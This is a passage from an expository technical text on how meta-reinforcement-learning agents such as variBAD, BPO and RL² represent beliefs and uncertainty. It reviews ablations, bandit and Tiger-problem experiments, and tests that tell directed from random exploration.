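| Training signal stops at the previous belief | Much lower on all three tasks | Inflexible |

When the decoder predicts only the past, the loss does not train the encoder to record which cells are empty. Until the agent finds the goal, every past reward is −0.1, so the decoder can predict the past perfectly by predicting −0.1 for every cell. Because the belief is the policy's only memory, a deterministic policy would repeat the same route in every episode if the belief stayed constant during the search. On the 14-cell route described earlier, it would find the goal in the first episode for 14 of the 21 possible positions, and never for the other seven. Its expected total reward over four episodes would be about 25.1, against 37.2 for Bayes-optimal play. This is a limiting case, since a trained encoder may pass on some information that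 the loss does not require.

Predicting only the next step requires the belief to encode a little more information, because the next cell may hold the goal. Zintgraf and colleagues conclude that this is still too little to guide the policy reliably.

The future-only variant performed well, but its map gave a chance of reward to some cells that the agent had already searched. An efficient searcher rarely returns to an empty cell, so training almost never penalises a wrong prediction there. A reader of the map would expect the agent to go back to those cells, but the policy's input is the belief itself, not the map, so a belief can support a good search even when its map is partly wrong. All four decoding targets also gave the correct goal once the agent had found it, so maps from that point on cannot distinguish a good belief from a poor one.

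The variances are just as easy to misread, because they depend on the prior. Suppose again that the agent has found the goal and the standard deviation of one entry has dropped to 0.1. With variBAD's usual prior, widening it to 0.5 in one step would add a penalty of 10.4. With a standard normal prior at every step, the narrow entry incurs the penalty of 1.81 each time, while an entry at 0.5 incurs only 0.32. Training then favours a wider distribution wherever the decoder can still identify the goal. In the grid trial that Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate, the agent finds the goal after about 25 steps, and with the fixed prior its variance then increases even though it has become certain of the goal.

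The fixed prior lowered return substantially only on PointRobot. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that ruling out unrewarded regions is harder under a fixed prior when reward is sparse. The KL term, which pulls the belief towards the prior, may also have contributed, since its listed weight was 1.0 for PointRobot and 0.01 for the grid.

Without the KL term, the variance carries almost no information. Noise in the sampled $m$ makes decoding harder and nothing rewards keeping it, so training shrinks the variances towards zero whatever the agent has seen. The policy must then have relied almost entirely on the means, yet return fell only slightly, which suggests that the means can hold most of what the policy needs. But removing the KL term also changes what the encoder puts into the means, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the variances.

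In the usual method, the KL term adjusts both the current belief and the previous one, which serves as the prior. This trains each belief to account for what the agent may discover next. Training only the current belief lowered return substantially in every task.

The size of the belief matters less. One or two entries were too few on the grid and in AntGoal, but every larger size gave decent results, and even 1,000 entries on the grid and 300 in AntGoal lowered return only a little. Zintgraf and colleagues also tried letting the reward signal help train the encoder. This helped slightly in AntDir, where the robot must run in an unknown direction, but in AntGoal it could lower return significantly if the reward signal was badly balanced against the encoder's usual training signal.

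In three of these variants (future-only prediction, the fixed prior and no KL term), the agent did well on the grid even though the picture of its belief was misleading. Such a picture may therefore not show how the agent explores, and an experimenter has to check it against what the agent does. The strongest check would be to alter a trained agent's belief at test time and see whether its route changes. Zintgraf and colleagues instead trained a new policy for each variant, so each policy could adapt to the quirks of its own belief.

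### An exact belief or only its most likely value

*Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2018) presents BPO, an algorithm that computes the agent's belief with a filter that applies Bayes' rule, instead of making the agent learn it. When the unknown quantity is continuous, such as the length of a robot's leg, the filter usually divides its range into bins. After each step, it multiplies each bin's probability by the probability of the observed next state under that bin, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Two small networks encode the state and the belief separately, and the policy takes both encodings as input.

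The comparison agent, UP-MLE, uses the same filter but receives only the most likely value. A third agent, EPOpt, has no belief and trains for the worst cases. Lee and colleagues also ran BPO without the separate encoders. The table gives average returns with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Full belief (BPO) | Most likely value only (UP-MLE) | Full belief, no encoders | No belief (EPOpt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
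| Tiger | 17.9 ± 0.6 | −9.8 ± 2.0 | 15.8 ± 0.6 | −19.9 ± 0.0 |
| LightDark | −166.7 ± 2.4 | −745.9 ± 22.3 | −867.9 ± 22.1 | −1891.2 ± 45.0 |
| Chain, 10 bins | 374.0 ± 6.9 | 378.2 ± 15.7 | 355.2 ± 7.0 | 267.9 ± 13.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 115.6 ± 3.5 | 108.9 ± 3.3 | 109.1 ± 3.1 | 107.0 ± 2.7 |
| Swimmer | 36.0 ± 0.4 | 37.6 ± 0.4 | 36.9 ± 0.6 | 27.9 ± 0.4 |
| Ant | 117.0 ± 2.7 | 111.7 ± 2.5 | 115.9 ± 3.9 | 112.5 ± 3.1 |

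In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger. Listening gives a noisy hint and a reward of −1, opening the safe door gives 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The expected reward for opening a door is positive only if the door is safe with a probability above 100/110, or about 91%. Suppose each hint is right 85% of the time. After one hint, opening the door more likely to be safe has an expected reward of −6.5. After two hints that agree, that door is safe with a probability of 97%, and the expected reward is 6.7. The most likely door is the same in both cases, so UP-MLE receives the same input and cannot tell when to stop listening. Lee and colleagues found that it opened a door too early. BPO listened until one door was much more likely, and its return came close to the 19.0 of a planner that approximates the optimal solution. EPOpt always listened, which gives a return of −19.9 over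 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.95.

In LightDark, the agent knows where the goal is but not where it is itself, and its position readings are less noisy near a light. BPO moved towards the light before going to the goal, while UP-MLE and EPOpt went straight for the goal. UP-MLE receives only the belief's most likely value, which is the mean because the belief is Gaussian, so it lacks the spread that BPO receives.

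However, BPO without separate encoders also received the spread, and it scored worse than UP-MLE. Access to the spread was therefore not enough, and the network also had to be able to use it.

The two agents performed almost equally well on the other tasks. In Chain, the agent moves along five states without knowing how often its actions go wrong. Both actions are equally informative, so there is no exploration to plan. On the simulated robots, the agent doesn't know the length of the limbs, but its belief typically settled on one candidate within a few steps. After that, the full distribution gave the policy little more information than that candidate alone.

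Lee and colleagues report only the best seed for each algorithm, so the intervals omit the variation between training runs. The gaps on Tiger and LightDark are far too large for this variation to explain easily, but the small differences on the robots are less certain. The experiments show that a point estimate is a poor substitute for a belief when the agent must give up reward to get information. They include no recurrent agent without a filter, however, so they leave open whether an agent with only memory could have learned the same behaviour.

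### A belief trained on the true task

The designer of the training tasks knows the details of each one and can use them to train the agent's beliefs. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, train a separate belief network to predict a description of the task, such as the goal's location, from the agent's experience so far. The agent does not need to be given the description at test time.

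This method approximates the true posterior without computing it. Each training trial supplies a pair, the task $w$ and the record $\tau_{:t}$. The average of $-\log b(w \mid \tau_{:t})$ over such pairs is smallest when $b$ equals the posterior. If the start state does not depend on the task, that posterior is

$$p(w \mid \tau_{:t}) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} P_w(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)\, R_w(r_i \mid s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}),$$

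where $P_w$ and $R_w$ are the probabilities of the next state and of the reward in task $w$. The agent's own action probabilities do not appear, because the agent chose its actions without seeing $w$. The belief network can therefore also learn from old trials played by earlier policies.

Humplik and colleagues compared their agent with a recurrent baseline that lacks the belief network, which they describe as essentially RL². The agent with the belief network generally learned faster or reached a higher return. On a bandit with 20 options and 100 pulls, over 15 repeats, teaching the network the true payoff probabilities worked better than teaching it the best option, and both beat the baseline. The supervised agent also outperformed every agent without supervision on four harder tasks, with three repeats each. In these tasks, a simulated cheetah must find an unknown running speed, a rolling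 ball must find a goal on a semicircle, a four-legged robot must do the same, and the ball must find a target from random rewards that arrive more often when it is close. The one exception was a simple semicircle task, where the training method discarded old data and left the belief network with too little to learn from. The results are learning curves, which show the direction of the difference but not its exact size.

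The baseline is not quite equal to the belief agent, which has an extra network and receives extra information in training. A closer control received the same task descriptions but used them to train the layers that choose actions and estimate value. It did worse than the belief agent on the bandit and on Numpad, in which the agent must discover the order in which to roll a ball over tiles in a 3×3 layout. This fits Beck and colleagues' finding that adding a task-prediction loss lowered the return of memory-only agents on the 5×5 grid. Prediction seems to help more when a separate network does it.

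These experiments do not test whether the spread matters, because the policy receives the activity of the belief network's second-to-last layer, which contains more information than the predicted distribution. Humplik and colleagues report that the policy performed worse in early experiments when they gave it samples from the predicted distribution instead, but they give no figures.

A person can read this method's beliefs because the network predicts a quantity with a known meaning. In Numpad, the probability of the true sequence jumped each time the ball discovered another tile. After two tiles were known, the belief included only their neighbours as candidates for the third, which matches a rule of the task. But as with variBAD's map, the readout comes from a layer that the policy does not see.

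### A belief handed to a failing agent

Alchemy is a video game in which the agent uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. A hidden set of rules, the chemistry, determines what each potion does and what each stone is worth. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, and each one stays fixed for ten episodes. (The designers call each of these episodes a "trial" and the whole series an "episode".) Some regularities hold in every chemistry, such as potions coming in three pairs with opposite effects.

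Wang, King and colleagues (2021) tested an agent with a transformer memory on a symbolic version of the game *Alchemy*, which removes the graphics and the movement. The agent scored 155.4, compared with 145.7 for picking stones and potions at random and 284.4 for a hand-coded "ideal observer", which keeps an exact belief and plans to the end of the current episode.

Wang and colleagues then retrained the same agent with the ideal observer's belief as an additional input. Its score rose far above the unaided agent's. Supplying the true chemistry instead raised the score further, close to the ideal observer's. They show these scores as bars without exact figures, with five to eight runs per condition. This is the cleanest comparison of its kind because the agents differ only in their input.

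The belief also changed the agent's behavior. The ideal observer uses fewer potions in the last episode than in the first because it no longer needs to experiment. The agent with the belief showed the same drop and exploited the pairing of the potions, while the unaided agent did neither. The agent with the true chemistry had nothing to find out, and its potion use did not fall either.

The unaided agent, however, failed to use information it already had. Wang and colleagues counted the chemistries that remained possible given each agent's actions, and found that the unaided agent's random dipping, though wasteful, had effectively revealed the chemistry. A measure of how much an agent's actions reduce uncertainty can therefore give a high score to an agent that has no plan for reducing it.

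Uncertainty also makes little difference to a good player's score in Alchemy. An agent that searches with full knowledge of the chemistry scores 288.5, only 4.1 points more than the ideal observer. Almost all of the unaided agent's shortfall therefore comes from poor inference or poor use of it, and very little from exploration that even a good player would need. The result is strong evidence that a belief helps an agent act on what it has seen, but weaker evidence that it helps the agent decide where to look.

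The agent could also improve without being given an explicit belief. When Wang and colleagues trained it to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present, its score on the symbolic game approached the ideal observer's without any additional input at test. These counts contain no information about uncertainty, but training on them was enough for the agent's memory to learn what else it needed. In later work, the agent in *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which plans ahead with a model during play, also improved significantly on the original agents' scores.

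### The mean without the variance

No published study appears to have trained a meta-reinforcement-learning agent such as variBAD on the mean of its learned belief but not the variance, though several experiments from 2026 come close.

In *Distill-Belief*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) study a simulated robot that searches for the source of a gas, heat or other field. Its policy normally receives the estimated location, a standard deviation for each axis, and a measure of overall spread. Removing the spread from the input lowered the success rate from 0.95 to 0.90 and raised the average number of steps from 18.7 to 20.4. Shi and colleagues do not make clear whether they also removed the standard deviations. If they kept them, the policy lost no information, because the overall spread is the square root of the sum of their squares. The robot is also rewarded for reducing uncertainty, so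 we cannot tell from this task whether an agent would seek information to earn some other reward.

For agents built on language models, *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists ten experiments, including one that would show the model only the most likely state, but that one is not among the three that were run. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) includes a variant whose written belief summarises the past without expressing uncertainty. This variant also trains the belief differently, which changes what the summary contains. In *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026), a robot controller succeeded less often when its belief had no random component, but the task tested control over long sequences of steps, not exploration.

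The LightDark comparison by Lee and colleagues withholds the spread of the belief, but it does not settle the question for learned beliefs. The mean in their filter is a position in space, which carries no information about uncertainty. In variBAD, the means can themselves encode uncertainty about the goal, so removing the variances might remove the agent's representation of uncertainty or leave nearly all of it in place.

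If a variBAD policy given only the means explored as well as one that also had the variances, variBAD's benefit would come from training a memory to predict rewards, and the policy would not need the separate variances. The falling variance in variBAD's plots would then accompany good exploration without guiding it. If the policy with only the means explored worse, mainly on tasks where gathering information means giving up reward, that would be direct evidence that the agent uses the variances.

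variBAD is well suited to this test, because the reward signal does not reach the encoder. An experimenter could train one policy on the means and variances and another on the means alone, with the same encoder, decoder and loss. Only the trials that each policy generates would then make the two encoders differ, and training both policies on one frozen encoder would remove that difference too. For a policy that receives both, the experimenter could also hold the variances at their starting values after the agent has found the goal. An agent that relies on them should start searching again.

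## Bandits and Tiger problems with known optimal play

If variBAD's means can encode uncertainty without its variances, the hidden state of a memory-only agent such as RL² might encode it too. Researchers can test this on problems small enough for a computer to find the exact belief and best action at every step. They compare these with the network's memory and actions.

### How training on reward can produce a belief

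Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why an agent might form beliefs without being designed to. Suppose a lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 in half of the training tasks and 0.2 in the other half, and the agent cannot see which kind it has. In 1,000 tasks, the first pull pays in about 400 of the 500 good ones and 100 of the 500 poor ones. The lever is therefore good in 80% of the tasks where the first pull pays, and in those tasks the second pull pays 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A network trained to predict the second payoff minimizes its squared error by estimating 0.68 after a first payoff. Bayes' rule gives the same number, but the network never has to apply it, because the possible tasks already appear in the right proportions among the training examples that share a history.

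The same reasoning covers the choice of actions. Write $h$ for the history of a trial so far, and $Q_M(h,a)$ for the reward the agent can expect over the rest of the trial if the true task is $M$, it takes action $a$ now, and it then follows its policy. Averaged over all the training trials that reach $h$, the expected reward is

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_M p(M \mid h)\,Q_M(h,a),$$

where the weights $p(M \mid h)$ are the exact belief. An agent that sees only the history earns the most by choosing the action with the highest $Q$ at every history, provided that its later choices are equally good. That is the Bayes-optimal policy. Training on total reward over many tasks therefore has the Bayes-optimal policy as its optimum, with the task distribution as the prior.

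To play this way, an agent's memory only has to distinguish histories that call for different behaviour later. If every bias of a coin is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after $t$ tosses with $n$ heads is $(n+1)/(t+2)$, so the order of the tosses does not matter. After 20 tosses there are 1,048,576 possible histories but only 21 beliefs. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to keep information over many steps, on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory, the states formed nearly the same lattice as in the exact solution. However, the training goal does not reward a compact memory, and a network that also stored the order of the tosses would predict just as well.

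The training signal also affects what the network learns. Ortega and colleagues describe how to train the same kind of network to copy experts that already know their tasks. The network's best output is then the average of the experts' actions, weighted by its belief about which task it faces, which amounts to posterior sampling. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained in much the same way. An expert that knows its task never gives up reward to gain information, so a network that copies it never learns to do so either.

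The argument requires an expressive enough network, a large enough memory, and training that reaches the optimum. If few histories can share a memory state, the number of separate responses to learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial. The argument doesn't cover histories that never occurred in training, such as those from longer trials. Training on reward adds another difficulty because the agent's own policy produces the data. Ortega and colleagues start from random actions and make the policy more decisive only gradually, so that the agent can learn the value of options that look poor at first.

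### Checking whether two agents compute the same thing

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on fourteen tasks of 20 steps each. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation from earlier ones, such as tosses of a biased coin or draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits, some with payoffs of 0 or 1 and others with continuous payoffs. They trained ten LSTM agents per task, and the bandit agents learned from reward alone.

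The benchmark for the bandits was a player that always pulls the lever with the highest Gittins index. Each lever's index is calculated from its own record and adds the value of learning more about the lever to its average payoff. Duan and colleagues note that this strategy is Bayes-optimal when play continues forever with discounted rewards. At the discount factor of 0.95 used here, 36% of the weight on rewards in endless play would fall after step 20, so the index slightly overvalues exploration in these short trials.

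Mikulik and colleagues found the trained agents' behaviour virtually indistinguishable from optimal play. The ten runs differed early in training, then converged on optimal play. Because two agents can make the same choices for different reasons, the team also compared the internal workings of the network and the exact Bayesian agent. Both are state machines that combine their current state with a new input to produce an output and a new state. For the Bayesian agent on a bandit with payoffs of 0 or 1, the state is the number of successes and failures for each lever.

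Machine $A$ simulates machine $B$ if some fixed translation turns every state of $B$ into a state of $A$ so that, when both machines receive the same inputs, the translated states of $B$ match the states $A$ goes through. $A$ must also produce the same output in each translated state as $B$ does in the original state. If each machine simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

Real networks never meet these conditions exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how far they fall short. They trained a small network on 500 trials to translate states and tested it on 500 others. *State dissimilarity* is the mean squared error between the translated and real states. *Output dissimilarity* is the change in behaviour after translation, which they measured for the bandits as a difference in reward because several policies can be equally good.

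Translating an LSTM's state into a Bayesian agent's belief is easier than the reverse. Suppose the LSTM sees heads, tails, heads in one trial and tails, heads, heads in another. The Bayesian agent ends both trials with the same belief, but the LSTM may end them in two different states. A translator can map both LSTM states to that one belief. In the opposite direction, it would have to map one belief to two different states, and the best it can do is output a point between them. The LSTM may never have been in such a state, and may act badly if placed there.

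Many studies use only the easy direction, which they call decoding, and train a reader to extract the belief from a network's memory. This is misleading because decoding can work even on an untrained network. On the bandit tasks, the LSTM's memory has 512 numbers. Even with random weights, it probably holds a different pattern for each history, and a flexible reader can work out the counts from that pattern, so the reader does the inference itself. Mikulik and colleagues found that the state dissimilarity of untrained bandit agents was often not significantly different from that of trained ones. A good decoding score therefore shows that a memory retains the evidence, but not that the agent has turned the evidence into a belief.

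The trained networks translated well into Bayesian agents, with low state and output dissimilarity. Translating Bayesian agents into the trained networks sometimes changed the outputs noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to networks that distinguish histories that lead to the same belief. They conclude that the two kinds of agent largely share a computational structure.

The result holds for small problems in which the optimum was within reach. When the team replaced the LSTM with a network that saw only the last few steps, performance dropped sharply, and on some tasks no longer window fully repaired it. Duan and colleagues' bandits show what happens when the problem grows but the memory stays adequate. Their figures are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 bandits:

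| Levers | Pulls | RL² | Gittins-index play | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 64.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 432.5 | 437.8 | 429.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 438.9 | 463.7 | 427.2 |

In the largest problem, RL² scored well below the Gittins strategy. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy that strategy, it matched the Gittins score. The network could therefore represent a near-optimal strategy, but training on reward did not find it. The argument of Ortega and colleagues assumes that training reaches the optimum, which did not happen here.

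### Adding prediction to the memory

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, asked whether training an agent's memory to predict makes it more like a belief. Their predictive agent follows variBAD's design. A recurrent network with 256 units feeds a narrow bottleneck layer that holds the means and variances of the latent distribution. This network is not trained to maximize reward. Unlike variBAD, the agent has decoders that predict only the next reward and observation for the chosen action, and it does not assume the hidden facts of the task stay fixed.

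For comparison, Kuo and colleagues built an RL² agent with the same recurrent network and a bottleneck of the same size but no decoders, and trained all of it on reward. This comparison is fairer than the one between variBAD and RL² on the 5×5 grid, where the networks differed in size and in how they received the state.

When variBAD's decoder predicted only the next step, the agent did worse on the grid. The predictive agent does well with next-step prediction, probably because of its tasks. In a bandit, every lever is one action away, so predicting the result of every lever requires the whole belief, whereas in a grid only the neighbouring cells are one action away.

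There were ten settings:

- a two-armed bandit with payoffs of 0 or 1, over 40 pulls
- three bandits whose levers switch between better and worse states during a trial
- the Tiger problem, with hints that are right 80% or 70% of the time
- the same two Tiger problems with a tiger that sometimes changes doors
- an 11-lever "oracle" bandit
- a cart that must find which end of a track is the goal, from noisy readings of its distance

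Both agents came close to the optimal return in eight of the ten problems. Only the predictive agent did so in the other two, the oracle bandit and the moving-tiger problem with 70% hints.

Kuo and colleagues then ran the simulation test in both directions and made it stricter by taking the histories from the Bayes-optimal agent instead of the trained network. The table shows state dissimilarities for the bottleneck layer, multiplied by 100 and averaged over at least five training runs.

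| Task | Agent to belief: RL² | Agent to belief: predictive | Belief to agent: RL² | Belief to agent: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit, payoffs 0 or 1 | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Switching bandit, identical levers | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Fixed tiger, 70% hints | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Moving tiger, 80% hints | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
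| Cart with a hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The belief-to-agent columns match Mikulik and colleagues' finding that RL² distinguishes histories that lead to the same exact belief. The predictive agent does so less. These columns need some care, however, because the target is each agent's own state, so a network with smaller activations would have a smaller error. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states before comparing them, but Kuo and colleagues do not describe doing so.

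The agent-to-belief columns have the same target for both agents, the exact belief. On the switching bandit and the Tiger problems, it could be recovered from RL²'s bottleneck at least as accurately as from the predictive agent's. RL²'s bottleneck had kept the information in the exact belief, along with unnecessary details. On the oracle bandit, however, it appears to have lost much of that information.

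The compact form also appears only in the layer where the design imposes it. On the two-armed bandit, the error from the belief to the predictive agent's own recurrent layer was 21.37, against 11.43 for RL², so the memory in that layer is less belief-like than RL²'s.

### The oracle bandit in numbers

One of the first ten levers is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. The eleventh lever, the oracle, gives a reward of one tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that lever 3 is the target. Each trial lasts six pulls.

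A first pull on one of the ten ordinary levers pays 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average, and the oracle pays 0.55. Asking the oracle therefore costs 0.85. In return, the agent can earn 5 on every later pull. With $T$ pulls left, its expected total is

$$0.55 + 5(T-1).$$

An agent that never asks can try the ordinary levers one by one and stay with the target once it finds it. It earns at least 1 on every pull and an extra 4 on each pull from the discovery onwards, which gives

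$$T + 0.2\,T(T+1)$$

for up to ten pulls. With one pull left, the oracle is worth 0.55 against 1.4, so asking is a mistake. With two left, it is already better to ask (5.55 against 3.2). Over the full six pulls the plans compare as follows, without discounting:

| Plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Ask the oracle, then pull the target | 25.55 |
| Try the ordinary levers one by one, then stay with the target | 14.4 |
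| Ask the oracle, ignore the payoff, then try the levers one by one | 11.55 |
| Pull a random ordinary lever every time | 8.4 |

With Kuo and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, the first two totals become 22.0 and 12.4.

Posterior sampling would never use the oracle, even with a perfect belief. Every task it can sample has an ordinary lever that pays 5, so it always pulls an ordinary lever and earns 14.4. Wang and colleagues observed this in 2016, when they introduced a version of the task with five pulls. Given the true prior, posterior sampling searched the levers and, if it found the target, kept pulling it.

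Kuo and colleagues report that RL² learned to pull the oracle first but then failed to use the payoff consistently. The table helps explain why training could settle on this behavior. Suppose an agent pulls the oracle and uses the payoff correctly in a fraction $q$ of trials, and searches the levers in the rest. Its expected total is $0.55 + 25q + 11(1-q)$, which exceeds 14.4 once $q$ is above about 0.2. An agent can therefore gain from pulling the oracle even if it misuses the payoff in most trials.

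The memory-only agent of Wang and colleagues, trained on reward alone, solved their version completely, consulting the oracle once and then pulling the target every time. Its payoffs arrived as a row of numbers with a single 1 marking the amount, so each of the oracle's payoffs had its own input. In Kuo and colleagues' version, the payoff is a single number, and the network must learn to tell 0.3 from 0.4 and link each to a different lever. Wang and colleagues also used an LSTM and a discount factor of 0.8, while Kuo and colleagues used a simpler recurrent network without an LSTM's mechanisms for long-term memory. The coding of the payoff is the most likely cause of the difference in results, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

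The error in translating RL²'s recurrent layer into the belief was 0.51, far below the 6.45 for the bottleneck, so much of the information about the target probably reached the recurrent layer and was lost on the way to the action. But even untrained networks do well at this kind of translation, so the recurrent layer may not have held that information in a form the rest of the network could use.

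Optimal play here requires very little representation of uncertainty, because the agent can always start with the oracle and then pull the lever that the payoff indicates, without weighing how sure it is. RL²'s failure on this task was therefore a failure to use information it had already obtained.

### Tiger problems

The Tiger problem tests more directly how an agent weighs evidence, because the agent should keep taking hints, each of which reduces its reward, at least until the probability that one door is safe exceeds about 91%. When hints are right 80% of the time, two more hints for one door than for the other raise that probability to 94%. When hints are right 70% of the time, the same lead gives 84%, so the agent needs a lead of three, which gives 93%.

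RL² came close to the optimal return in both versions with a fixed tiger. In the Tiger experiment of Lee and colleagues, an agent that received only the most likely door from an exact filter opened doors too early. RL² has no filter, but its memory learned from reward alone to track how strong the evidence was. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a memory-only agent can use uncertainty.

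In the harder version, the tiger stays behind its door with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise switches. Old hints therefore become less reliable, and before each new hint the probability $b$ that the tiger is behind a given door moves towards one half, to $0.1 + 0.8b$. With 70% hints, even an endless run of agreeing hints raises the probability to only 92.4%, and it takes five in a row to pass the 91% mark. If the tiger can also move between the last hint and the opening of the door, the probability never rises above 84%, and opening always loses on average. In trials that run to their full length, the best policy is therefore close to always listening.

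On the hardest Tiger problem, a policy that listens at every step would earn nearly the optimal return without tracking a belief. The predictive agent's success there could therefore mean that it timed its few openings well, or only that it learned to avoid the doors. RL² fell short, which shows that it did not reliably learn even that.

Kuo and colleagues also tested agents trained with 70% hints on 80% hints without further training, again with a moving tiger. The predictive agent scored −15.94 ± 3.82, which they call near-optimal, and RL² scored −25.56 ± 1.80. Trials in this task last 30 to 40 steps, and an agent that only listened would score −15.7 over 30 steps and −17.4 over 40. The predictive agent could therefore have earned its score by listening alone. RL² did worse than an agent that never opens a door, so opening doors must have lost it reward on average.

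Even a perfect Bayesian agent would be at a disadvantage in this transfer test. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that Bayes-optimal agents are ambiguity-neutral, meaning they act in unfamiliar situations as if the uncertainty were known. An agent trained only on 70% accurate hints has no reason to expect more accurate ones, so it gives each hint too little weight. On the Tiger problem this makes it too cautious, which reduces its reward only slightly. If it were trained on the more accurate hints and tested on the 70% ones, it would be too bold and could open the wrong door more often. Success in one direction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned a general way of updating beliefs.

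In a second transfer test, Kuo and colleagues trained agents on oracle bandits whose target was always among levers 1 to 5, and then continued training with targets among levers 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new targets significantly faster.

### Uncertainty or a better training signal

Mikulik et al. and Kuo et al. observed the same mismatch in memory-only agents but judged it differently. Mikulik et al. consider it a minor departure from equivalence that is to be expected because reward training gives no incentive to forget irrelevant details. Kuo et al. treat it as inadequate learning that could limit how well an agent adapts and generalises. Their own results support the milder view for ordinary performance, since RL² had the less compact memory in all ten settings and still came close to the optimal return in eight. The stricter view is more relevant to an observer who wants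 to read the agent's belief, because a memory with many states for the same belief is harder to interpret.

A network may also learn more slowly if it gives different states to two histories that lead to the same belief, because it has to learn the right action for each state or generalise from one to the other. The extra learning needed is small in a bandit with two levers and 20 pulls, but it could become serious in larger problems. This may be one reason why reward training fell short in the largest bandit that Duan and colleagues tested.

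Two ablations by Kuo and colleagues help locate the source of the predictive agent's advantage. Training the recurrent network on the reward signal as well as the prediction signal brought no improvement, which agrees with Zintgraf and colleagues' choice to separate the two in variBAD. Removing the KL term, which penalises changes in the hidden distribution, made little difference on the easier tasks and helped slightly on the switching bandits, but it greatly worsened results on the two hardest tasks. In the oracle bandit, the error from agent to belief rose from 0.08 to 24.4, worse than RL²'s 6.45.

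The oracle bandit also shows why one direction of the simulation test is not enough. Without the KL term, the error in predicting the agent's states from the belief states was 2.64, almost as low as the 2.33 with it, probably because states that hardly vary are easy to predict from anything.

The KL term might matter because it preserves a useful variance or because it keeps the network from storing irrelevant detail, and the ablation cannot separate these explanations. Kuo and colleagues also varied the size of the hidden distribution on the oracle bandit. With one or two entries, the agent scored poorly and its states were a poor match for the belief. Larger sizes, up to 32, all worked about equally well.

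Most of the evidence favours the explanation that prediction is a better training signal. In the largest bandit, Duan and colleagues closed the gap by changing only the training signal, teaching the agent to copy Gittins play without estimating uncertainty. In the oracle bandit, reward training teaches the network about a payoff of 0.3 mainly when the agent happens to pull lever 3 afterwards, while prediction also teaches it something when the agent pulls lever 4 and receives 1. On the fixed-tiger problems, where an agent most clearly needs to track how sure it is, the two agents did about equally well.

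## Separating uncertainty-driven choices from noise

A good bandit score shows that an agent balances exploring and exploiting well, but not why it tried a particular lever. It may have pulled a worse-looking lever because it knew little about that lever, or because its policy sometimes picks at random. Psychologists have the same problem with people, whose beliefs they cannot observe directly, and have developed a test that needs only a record of choices and payoffs.

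The test separates *directed exploration*, in which a player favours an option because it is uncertain, from *random exploration*, in which choices become more variable and the player sometimes picks the option that looks worse. Random exploration is broader than undirected exploration because the amount of randomness can depend on what is still unknown.

### A regression on choices

Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard University, used the test in 2018 on people playing a bandit with two levers. The analyst first works out what an ideal Bayesian learner would believe after each pull. For each lever this belief is a bell curve with a mean $Q$, the estimated payoff, and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the uncertainty. When the player pulls a lever and receives a payoff $r$, the belief about that lever changes to

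$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q), \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of single payoffs around the lever's average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, describe the game's settings. The levers' averages have a variance of 100 across games, $s^2$ is 10, and a game lasts ten pulls. The uncertainty about a lever therefore starts at 10, falls to 3.0 after one pull and reaches 1.05 after nine.

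Three quantities then predict the next choice: the difference in estimated value, $V = Q_1 - Q_2$, the difference in uncertainty, $RU = \sigma_1 - \sigma_2$, and the total uncertainty, $TU = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$. The probability of choosing lever 1 is

$$P(\text{lever 1}) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2\,RU + w_3\,\frac{V}{TU}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $x$, so that $\Phi(0)$ is 0.5 and $\Phi(1)$ is 0.84. The analyst looks for the weights that best match the player's choices.

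If only $w_1$ differs from zero, the player follows the estimated values with a fixed amount of noise. This is close to the common softmax rule, which makes an agent choose better-looking actions more often, but not always. A positive $w_2$ adds an uncertainty bonus that favours the lever the player knows less about. Posterior sampling corresponds to $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ and $w_3 = 1$. The sampler draws a payoff for each lever and pulls the one with the higher draw. The difference between the two draws has mean $V$ and standard deviation $TU$, so the sampler chooses lever 1 with probability $\Phi(V/TU)$.

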